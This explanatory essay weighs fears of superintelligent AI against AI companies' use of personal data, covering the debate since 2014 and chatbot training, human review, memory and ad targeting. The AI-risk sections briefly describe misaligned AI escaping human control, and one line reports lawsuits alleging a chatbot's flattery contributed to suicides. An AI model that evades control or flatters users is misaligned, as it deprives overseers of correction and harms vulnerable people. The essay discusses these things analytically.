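# Should worry about superintelligent AI give way to worry about data exploitation by AI companies?

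## The two worries and what it would mean for one to give way

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) often sets two worries against each other. The first is about what AI companies already do with people's data: what they collect, how long they keep it, what they build from it and who gains. The second is that future machines might outmatch people and act against them. Many critics say that talk of future machines distracts from what companies are doing now, which should come first. Others reply that the larger danger still deserves attention and that the two worries need not compete.

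### The terms

Data exploitation is the critics' term for a company collecting, keeping or using people's data for its own gain in ways they did not knowingly accept or cannot realistically refuse. The term implies disapproval and covers both lawful and unlawful practices. Joseph Jones, a media scholar at West Virginia University, gives typical examples in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*: Google kept collecting data from people who used Chrome's "Incognito" mode, insurers monitor sleep apnoea machines to deny coverage, and period-tracking apps share intimate details with Facebook.

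Several of the firms on that list do not build AI. Jones ties them to AI because companies feed such records to machine-learning systems that estimate what will influence each person. He says companies then use the estimates to keep people engaged and producing more data. He also objects to the consent that companies ask for, arguing that developers do not know exactly how their systems work and so cannot tell anyone what clicking "accept" permits. An essay in Truthout calls the wider business model surveillance capitalism, an economy that treats human experience as free raw material.

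Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all areas of thought. A chess program that beats every human doesn't qualify, because it excels at only one thing. The Conversation defines superintelligence as superiority on all tasks and calls the idea even more speculative than human-level general AI. People worry that superintelligence poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual concern is that misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, leads to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

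"Robots" is a poor name for this worry. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) uses "robots" in its headline, but Musk's tweets refer to AI and "digital superintelligence". In this debate the word means machines that act on their own aims, and these don't need bodies. Software that can write code, send messages and move money could do its damage from a data centre. It need not be conscious or hostile either, though people who dismiss the worry often describe it that way. *What, Me Worry?*, a 2023 column in MIT Sloan Management Review, dismisses the version seen in films, an AI "gaining consciousness and waging war on humans".

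### The contrast from 2014 to 2026

Musk returned to the theme that October at an MIT symposium, where he said AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). The best-known answer came within months from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil, for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, and he did not know how to work on it productively now.

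Ng reused the Mars line for years, about "killer robots" in one place and about "evil superintelligence" in his own answer to *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*. He later added, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), that hype about evil AI was whitewashing a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. Later critics have pointed to present harms other than job loss. An argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms does not by itself show that data exploitation is the one that most needs attention.

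The dispute became widespread in 2023. In March, Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied with the linguist Emily Bender and two other co-authors that the letter ignored present harms, including "data theft". In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of current AI, left Google and spoke about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise science fiction presented as science and attend to today's problems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in a public debate in Toronto in June against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat.

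The same month, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the extract that the AI Now Institute published, *Nature* complains that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Replies followed quickly. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) attacked the editorial, while *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) rejected the choice between the two worries and argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

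The quarrel intensified again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* this was "not unreasonable". Within a week, Lennard (2026) had restated the 2023 objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, with data centres and "AI war machines" as the neglected harms. Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter* raises both worries, complaining of a headlong race towards superintelligence and of companies pressing people to hand their passwords, bank details and identities to AI agents, which are systems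 that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser.

### Four claims that travel together

Much of the confusion comes from treating separate claims as one. In TechRadar's *Stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* (September 2026), Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at Surfshark, calls the threat "fictional" and the warnings a marketing move. The article presents both claims as reasons to look at fraud, privacy and the environment instead. He may be right about all of this, but each claim needs separate evidence.

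One claim is that superintelligence is improbable. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the writer Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. He still thinks the subject merits discussion, since his title warns that trying to build superintelligence can itself cause harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species, but they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. The most relevant technical evidence concerns whether AI systems keep gaining general ability and whether they can take over the research that improves them. Newport dismisses the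 second idea as a trope from the 1960s.

A second claim is that superintelligence is distant. Ng held this view in 2015, and a person can hold it while thinking the danger is real. In 2016 he said, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this," but added that he did not want to sit on one (Fortune 2016). Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, and the record of past forecasts, help in judging how distant it is. The time needed to prepare also matters, though Ng's comparison leaves it out. Whether a danger forty years away counts as distant depends on whether safeguards would take five years to develop or fifty.

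The third claim is that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of this claim on the Lex Fridman podcast in March 2024. He said that safety researchers' focus on AI escaping control had pushed other serious AI risks out of the discussion, though he was glad that somebody worked on it. Altman can hardly think superintelligence improbable, since his company is trying to build it. Because the distraction claim is about human attention, no finding about how powerful machines will become could confirm or refute it. Researchers could test it by measuring news coverage, legislative time and research money, or by running experiments on whether people who read about extinction come to care less about present harms.

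The last claim is that talk of superintelligence benefits AI companies. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Her point doesn't depend on how likely or how close superintelligence is. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a stronger version, in which technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Lobbying records, investors' behaviour and the laws that companies support or oppose would all be relevant evidence. None of it would show that the warnings are false, because a true warning can also be good for business. Critics can have commercial interests too. Surfshark sells privacy software and gains when customers worry about privacy, which is a reason to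 check Kaciulis's figures but not to assume they are wrong.

### Where the speakers part company

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where arguments about AI risk conflict. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to break each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned extinction or existential risk (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral).

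The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. The models judged that in 82 per cent of the pairs, no one person could hold both conclusions. They also traced each clash to its roots, meaning the disagreements that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Speakers stated facts more often than anything else, but disagreed about them least relative to how often they came up.

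| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the pairs | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

For example, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, says fears of rogue superintelligence are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, says permanent control of it is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether countermeasures can still follow threats, as they have in the past, when there is no second chance. LeCun's view fits none of the four claims above, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in small steps and people to keep it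 under control.

The study's catalogue of arguments also roughly shows how common the four claims are among these guests. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which combines the claim that it is improbable with the claim that it is distant. Two based their argument on its being far off. Four complained that fear of doom crowds out concrete harms or can be used to steer regulation, the closest the catalogue comes to the claim that such talk serves somebody's interests. These counts may reflect the guest list more than the state of opinion. Among the pessimists, twelve speakers described a misaligned superintelligence and only four described a hostile uprising like the one in *Terminator*.

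The study is much less help in deciding which worry should come first. Koçak and colleagues excluded differences of emphasis, so two guests who both accept that extinction is possible, and differ only on how much attention it should get, do not count as disagreeing. The models first flagged a conflict between Ng's complaint that talk of AI alignment distracts from job losses and the economist Paul Krugman's view that current automation is no new kind of threat, but then could not find a premise on which the two men disagreed. Ng was talking about which problems deserve attention. The researchers counted 57 conclusions about surveillance and data privacy but did not pair them. The method also calls for some caution, because models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI sorted a debate about the industry that makes them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation,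 but they were checking the extraction, not the verdicts on who disagrees with whom.

### Three ways to give way

Critics who want the superintelligence worry to give way are asking for different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The *Nature* headline, taken literally, asks people to drop the subject. This is the hardest demand to justify, because it requires either a probability of extinction so low that the risk deserves little weight, or good reason to think that nothing done now could help. Evidence that the talk distracts people or enriches companies would not be enough, since neither effect would make a real danger smaller. *Nature and the machines* complains that the journal never considered the consequences of being wrong. Some people who do not share the alarm also thought the editorial was too hasty. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post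 on an economics blog, calls the worried camp "doomsters" but sides with them here because the editorial dismissed their concerns without engaging them.

A more modest demand is to rank worry about superintelligence second, as an October 2026 column in ITWeb does. The column grants that future risks "deserve investigation" but objects to an agenda centred on them because it could divert attention from surveillance, insecure products and concentrated power. Justifying this ranking requires evidence comparing how large and how likely each harm is, and how much an extra year of work or an extra law would reduce it. The ranking will also depend partly on values that measurement can't settle, such as how much weight to give people not yet born.

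In the third version, superintelligence ranks second for now. Ng's Mars comparison fits this version, because he accepted that overpopulation on Mars would be a pressing issue once it happened. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) fits it too. Responding to a statement on extinction risk that AI executives and professors had signed that May, it argues that global priorities must be urgent as well as important, and points to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. It adds, as a test of sincerity, that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once.

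A ranking of the two worries that depends on timing can become outdated. In 2015 Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, and in 2026 Hubinger spoke of a decade. Both figures are personal judgements, and Ng's may prove more accurate. But anyone who puts the danger from superintelligent AI second for now should say what date, capability or kind of accident would move it up, because otherwise their position is hard to distinguish from dropping the subject.

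## How AI companies collect personal data and what they use it for

Outsiders can examine data exploitation now, unlike the dangers of superintelligent AI. AI companies describe many of their practices in privacy policies and help pages, and journalists and academics have found out more. Consider, for example, a teacher in California who posted on public forums for years, sometimes about her health, and who now uses the free version of ChatGPT. AI companies can get her words from web pages and from her chats, and can also use them to choose advertisements. How much the companies tell her, and what she gives up by refusing, differ considerably among these three uses.

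### Web pages

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text, called training data. To collect it, developers run crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. During training, the model predicts each next word in the text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make good predictions more likely. The training data may include the teacher's forum posts. It may also include pages she didn't write, including obscure ones that search engines rank too low for most people to find, and records that hackers stole and published.

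*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what six US developers disclose about how they collect and use personal data. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all acknowledge training on public web data, while Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training. Only OpenAI and Meta add that this data may contain personal information. OpenAI gives the most detail and says it leaves out material behind paywalls or on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. Those exclusions do not cover an old post on an open forum, even if its author wrote it for a few dozen regulars.

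People have almost no way to refuse when AI developers collect their personal information from the web. Developers often copy it without the knowledge of the people it describes, who may never have used a chatbot. A website's owner can block crawlers, and a growing number do, but someone who only posted there cannot. Deleting the post does not remove copies that companies already hold. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see, correct and delete data that a business holds about them, but it excludes most publicly available information.

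The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), goes further by requiring a legal basis for any use of personal data, public or not. In the Stanford study, every developer whose policies mentioned the GDPR claimed "legitimate interest", which allows a business to use data without asking, as long as its need does not override people's rights.

Web scraping fits the critics' definition of data exploitation more easily than any other use in this section, because people can't in practice refuse it. It is also the least personal use, because a developer has no particular interest in the teacher and wants her posts only as a tiny part of a huge body of text. The main risk to her is that a model may later repeat or infer something about her. Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data from their training text.

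Web text is also running short. Developers admit they have scraped as much English-language text as they can, according to King and colleagues, and more websites now block them. Some companies have responded by buying licences to use data. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI say they do this, and Google has reportedly bought access to Reddit posts. Another response is to use what customers type into a company's own chatbot, which competitors cannot scrape.

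### Chats as training data

According to OpenAI's *Privacy policy*, the company collects prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from other services that a user connects. Chatbot conversations also tend to include context that a form would miss. A medical form might record that someone has HIV, whereas a person asking a chatbot for advice might also explain how they caught it.

King and her four Stanford co-authors chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, these firms' chatbots have nearly 90 per cent of the US market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They then opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the policies a new user would see, bringing the total to 28 documents. They sorted the provisions by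 hand, using categories from California's law, parts of the GDPR and new categories for AI training, and a second team member checked each person's work.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. Under this opt-out default, a company uses a person's data unless that person finds the control and refuses. The table gives the main findings, including a change Anthropic made in September 2025.

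| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Chats of under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Probably | None specified | Some indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | 30 days if the user refuses training, otherwise five years | Does not allow under-18s |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default, three years for chats that reviewers have read | Trains on them if the teenager opts in |
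| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | None clear | No stated limit | Probably trains on them |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | Deletes periodically | Does not train on them |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Some indefinitely | Probably trains on them |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in Nova that Amazon may keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table marks Amazon as "not specified". They also list an opt-out for Google in the table but write in the text that Google offers no clear way to opt out. Although every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly to investigate abuse or check quality, the table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so.

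King and colleagues' finding that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats needs similar care. One of the four, Google, asks teenagers to opt in first. The researchers describe another, Amazon, as accepting users from 13 in their text but as not accepting minors in their table. The other two, Meta and OpenAI, did not explain how they treat teenagers' chats, and the researchers inferred from this that both probably use them like anyone else's. Still, a parent reading those policies couldn't have ruled it out, and a company can easily settle the matter, as Microsoft did by stating plainly that it does not train on under-18s' data.

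A more general limit of reading policies is that they show only what companies reserve the right to do. When a company wrote that it "may" train on something, the researchers assumed that it did unless the company said otherwise. Policies also change quickly, and several changed during the review, so the retention periods in the table describe policies as they stood in 2025.

Anthropic made the largest change. Until September 2025 it was the only one of the six that trained on chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless the user refused. A year later, training by default seems to be as common as ever. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes the training setting as switched on in every chatbot its writer could think of, including many paid plans, though this is a journalist's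 impression, not a systematic check.

In ChatGPT, the setting is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object to this wording because it makes refusal look selfish. A bigger obstacle is that most people never change a default, especially one that governs something they can't see. Refusing mainly takes attention and time, because the teacher has to learn that the setting exists and find it. She also has to switch it off early, since doing so does not withdraw earlier chats. She can delete those, but OpenAI may already have copied them into a training set with the identifying details removed. For a single sensitive conversation, she can open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days and does not train on. Google has a similar feature with a three-day limit.

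AI companies typically don't train on business customers' chats unless those customers ask to be included. By default, then, an employer's sales figures get better protection than the questions an employee asks about her depression on a personal account.

Some companies also train their AI models on data from their other products. Meta includes posts, photos and captions from its platforms, but not private messages. Microsoft includes data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its ads. The researchers could not tell from Google's policies whether it uses work in Google Docs to train Gemini. Of the six companies, only Microsoft committed in its policies to removing names, phone numbers, addresses and other specific identifiers before training.

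### The people who read chats

Learning to predict text does not teach a model which of two answers people would prefer. Companies therefore pay reviewers to compare answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind reviewers rate highly. Real conversations are valuable for this because they show what users want.

In May 2025, only Google and OpenAI discussed this kind of review in the policies that King and colleagues read. Google asked users not to enter anything confidential or anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is hard to follow for someone who wants the chatbot's help with a confidential problem.

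Reporters have since shown that the practice is more common than those policies suggested. In 2025 contract workers told Business Insider that they read intimate conversations with Meta's chatbot and routinely saw information that identified the users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material. Meta did not deny the access in its statement to Fortune (2025). It said that it has strict policies on access to personal data and limits what contractors see, but that its published policies allow contractors on personalisation projects to see certain personal information.

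The fullest account, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, concerns OpenAI. It uses leaked documents and real prompts to describe a programme in which hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* relays more details. A reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do, then rates several possible answers from one to seven. The programme's aims include less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. The reviewer also sees a "user memories summary" of the person's earlier dealings with ChatGPT, which can include their location.

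Reviewers do not see usernames. Before they see a chat, OpenAI runs it through software called Privacy Filter, which removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and details that are personal only in context. For example, it would probably remove a teacher's name but might leave in a remark that she is the only chemistry teacher at a particular school and starts cancer treatment on Monday.

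OpenAI had disclosed that people may review users' content, but few users are likely to have seen the disclosure. When 404 Media asked whether it had told users, OpenAI did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". King and colleagues had also found human review mentioned in OpenAI's policies a year earlier. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. The chats themselves are better evidence that users were unaware, because in a number of them the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange secret.

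The same training setting also controls this kind of review, and OpenAI leaves it on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. Users who turn it off opt out of both training and this review, which is separate from OpenAI's manual safety checks.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has people review its users' chats, as it confirmed to 404 Media. It does this only for users who have the training setting on, and first removes account identifiers such as email addresses, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. 404 Media has also reported that contractors who rate image edits by Microsoft's Copilot see users' real prompts and uploaded photos, as Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) notes.

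### Memory

Training changes a model for all its users, while personalisation uses what a company knows about one person to shape that person's conversations. In May 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI offered personalisation in their chatbots, and Microsoft and OpenAI had it on by default. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, stored a user's name, interests and goals.

The information a chatbot stores about a user can be detailed. *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes how the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its stored summary of him. The summary had sections on how he liked his answers, which topics he had raised, "helpful user insights" and data about his use of the service. The method required a paid account with the chat-history setting on.

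The Stanford team found no personalisation in Anthropic's policies for Claude, but Claude has since gained a memory as well. Willison prefers its design, in which Claude searches past chats in a step the user can inspect, whereas ChatGPT adds remembered material automatically.

If the teacher refuses memory, she will have to explain again that she teaches 14-year-olds and has a limited budget. Many people will leave the feature on to avoid such repetition. But OpenAI also has other uses for the summary that memory creates. The summary can go to a reviewer along with her chats, and it can help choose the ads she sees. King and colleagues discuss this kind of reuse in terms of purpose limitation, the principle that a company should use data only for the purpose for which it was collected.

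### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on more expensive plans. By August, OpenAI had extended ads to Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

OpenAI chooses ads in ChatGPT by matching information from the advertiser with information about the user. Someone planning meals, for example, might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. The advertiser supplies the ad, a link and "context hints", which OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* defines as descriptions of conversations where the product may be relevant. For the user, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the current conversation, general location and language. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, memory and the user's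 reactions to earlier ads. When several ads fit, it weighs relevance and each advertiser's bid.

OpenAI states that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, only totals such as views and clicks. It does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, in Temporary Chats, or in accounts it believes belong to under-18s. Excluding under-18s itself depends on analysing behaviour, because OpenAI estimates age partly from the topics people discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT.

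The teacher can turn off personalisation for free, but she will still see ads based on her current conversation. If she turns off ads altogether and stays on the Free plan, she gets fewer messages and may lose image generation and deep research, a tool for longer investigations. To keep those and avoid ads, she must pay for Plus or Pro. A Go subscriber already pays, but to avoid ads she must either pay more or return to the Free plan.

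### Contact lists and 404 Media's test

Since May 2026 advertisers have also been able to upload lists of people. A list can contain email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers that Google assigns to Android phones, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. OpenAI checks which entries match its users, and the advertiser can then show an ad only to those users, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. A furniture shop that has the teacher's phone number from an old delivery can use it to reach her in ChatGPT.

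An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to restrict an ad to a list or change its bids for one. This minimum, which also applies to what remains after an advertiser subtracts one list from another, stops anyone from aiming an ad at one person or a small group. OpenAI originally barred all use of smaller lists but later allowed them for exclusions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, considers this consistent with the rule's purpose, because excluding a few people does not single them out for an ad. The minimum gives less protection to people in a large but revealing group, such as the customers of a debt adviser.

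Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, tested the system in October 2026 by placing two ads with the message that ChatGPT isn't private and that OpenAI hires people to read chats. He set the context hints to reach people discussing privacy or AI. In *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026), he writes that he made his ad without using anybody's personal data. His test therefore shows that an outsider can easily place an ad by topic. The evidence on contact lists is OpenAI's own instructions to advertisers, which are clear enough about what the tool does.

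Cox's report does not contradict OpenAI's central assurance that advertisers cannot read chats. OpenAI told him that advertisers also cannot see which individuals matched a list, and that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's February announcement, promised guardrails against narrow targeting, and the 25,000 minimum is one of them. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked whether it hashes raw uploads, as Meta's system does. Hashing turns each address into a scrambled code that computers can compare without displaying the original.

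OpenAI also tells users that it selects ads with "information that stays within ChatGPT", but a phone number uploaded by an advertiser comes from outside ChatGPT. The same help page mentions that advertisers make "targeting selections", but it does not explain that these can include a list with the teacher's phone number on it. She would have to read instructions meant for advertisers to learn that. The page also does not state whether turning off personalisation removes her from such lists. OpenAI advises advertisers not to use them in European countries where personalisation is unavailable, which suggests that it might.

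OpenAI may also receive information from other websites. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do* describes how a researcher who publishes as Buchodi studied 936 OpenAI pixels, pieces of tracking code that advertisers place on their sites. A visit to ChatGPT could leave a cookie, a small identifying file, in the person's browser for up to a year. When the same browser later opened an advertiser's site, the pixel could send that identifier to OpenAI along with part of the page's address. Some addresses concerned a medical condition, debt services or a form for starting a lawsuit.

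Buchodi did not observe OpenAI linking these visits to anyone's ChatGPT account, though the design would make that possible. The identifier turned up in roughly one in five of the ChatGPT sessions tested, all in Chrome on Android. Apple's Safari blocks this type of cookie. OpenAI had not answered the researcher's questions when the findings appeared. This kind of cross-site tracking is routine in online advertising, and Google and Meta have done it for years, but its connection to a service where people discuss their illnesses and debts at length is new.

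OpenAI also shares some data to promote its own products. In an email of 30 April 2026, it told free users that it shares details such as cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners so that users may see ads for ChatGPT elsewhere, such as on Instagram. OpenAI says the email addresses are hashed, and it does not share chats for this purpose. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that WIRED found the setting switched on in two free accounts and off for paying users. Users who find the setting can turn it off without losing anything.

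Meta, which was already an advertising company when it added a chatbot, announced in October 2025 that it would begin using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. OpenAI uses chats to choose ads inside ChatGPT, whereas under Meta's plan a question to the chatbot can affect what a person later sees on Facebook or Instagram.

### Consent in Europe

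In the United States, the teacher has to opt out of personalised ads, but if she lived in Germany, she would have to opt in. OpenAI has chosen consent as its legal basis in the EU, according to Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so ignoring the request counts as refusing it. People can also withdraw their consent at any time.

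OpenAI launched ads in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. The ads there were not personalised at first. A week later, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads draw on the current topic, general location and type of device, and that OpenAI will ask before it uses anything more. This limits how far back the company can look, but the current conversation may itself be very revealing.

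Declining personalisation does not remove ads. Clara Westbrook, a data privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that users who don't want their data used for any kind of advertising may feel pressure to move to a paid plan. OpenAI does offer a free version without ads, but it has lower usage limits.

Meta took much longer than OpenAI to settle on consent as its legal basis for personalised ads in Europe. It first argued that the ads were part of its contract with users, but regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. It tried legitimate interest next, before relying on consent. OpenAI could learn from that history, and its more cautious start in Europe probably owes more to the law than to a different view of its users, since its first ads in the United States used past chats among other signals.

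### What the companies offer in return

The companies argue that their use of personal data benefits users, and to some extent it clearly does. Microsoft says that training on varied, real conversations helps Copilot serve different languages, regions and cultures. Human review of real conversations can also make serious faults easier to notice and fix. One aim of Project Lily is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and several lawsuits allege that an earlier model's flattery contributed to users' suicides.

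Researchers can hardly ever isolate the effect of a particular piece of training data, so it is difficult to say how much the data improves the models. This also means that one person's refusal would make almost no difference to the model. The companies need most people not to refuse, which is why the default matters so much to them. Yet Anthropic built leading models while training only on the chats of users who had agreed, and all the companies serve business customers without training on their chats by default. Companies can therefore ask first, although Anthropic's decision to stop doing so suggests that it expected to gain from the extra data.

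OpenAI argues that the Free and Go plans are expensive to run and that ads help pay for them. Only around 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users were paying for Plus or Pro in the summer of 2026, according to a figure from The Information cited by Digiday, so a service with neither ads nor free access would exclude many people. But this is an argument for ads in general, and OpenAI runs ads in Europe without using memory or past chats, though such ads may earn less.

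Finally, the companies argue that users have control. OpenAI lets people see which ads they have viewed, delete the data behind them, switch off personalisation and pay to remove ads altogether. In March 2026 it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. These figures are the company's own and date from before it introduced contact lists. A low rate of complaint is also weak evidence of consent when the explanation is on a help page for advertisers, because users can't object to something they don't know about.

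## Which harms from data use are documented

Most of the practices that critics call data exploitation are not known to have caused anyone to lose money or a job, but a few have put innocent people in jail. Lists of AI harms tend to group both kinds together, which makes some of the evidence look stronger than it is.

The evidence comes in three grades. A practice is something a company does with data that people object to, such as training on chats by default. An exposure is an event that lets people see data they shouldn't. A measured injury is a loss of money, liberty, work or health that somebody can document. The grades reflect how much the evidence establishes, not how wrong the conduct is. A woman who learns that a contractor has read her questions about a miscarriage may reasonably feel wronged even if nothing else happens to her.

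Harm from the use of people's data for training, human review and advertising is mostly presumed. Researchers can measure such practices closely without showing that they harm anyone. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined memories that ChatGPT had stored about a group of users and found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 per cent of them and psychological information in 52 per cent. This is good evidence of how revealing the memory feature can be, but it doesn't establish that the feature left anyone worse off.

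### Conversations that strangers could read

In 2025 OpenAI briefly let people tick a box that made a shared ChatGPT conversation visible to search engines. *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reported that a researcher then collected nearly 100,000 of them. They included discussions of confidential contracts and a draft of a last message to an ex-girlfriend, and some contained people's names. OpenAI pointed out that users had to choose to share, but it withdrew the option because people could too easily reveal things by accident. It also asked search engines to remove the pages, but this did not delete the copies that outsiders already held.

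Anthropic had a similar problem a year later. In July 2026, *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) described Claude chats and creations that anyone could find through Google, including meeting notes and a dashboard apparently made to analyse medical bills. The people who made them may not have realised that strangers could see them.

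ChatGPT prompts have also leaked without users sharing them. From September 2025, website owners began to find entries that were plainly questions to a chatbot, some more than 300 characters long, in Google Search Console, a tool that shows which searches brought up their pages. Jason Packer, an analytics consultant, reviewed 200 of them on one site. He and a colleague, Slobodan Manić, think a faulty box on one ChatGPT page added the page's web address to whatever the user typed and almost always triggered a web search (Belanger, 2025, *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*). In their explanation, Google broke the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", so the prompts appeared in the reports of sites that ranked highly for those words.

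OpenAI said it had fixed a glitch that affected "a small number of search queries". It did not say how many or confirm the explanation, so the scale remains unknown. The entries carried no usernames, so a prompt identified its writer only if it contained identifying details.

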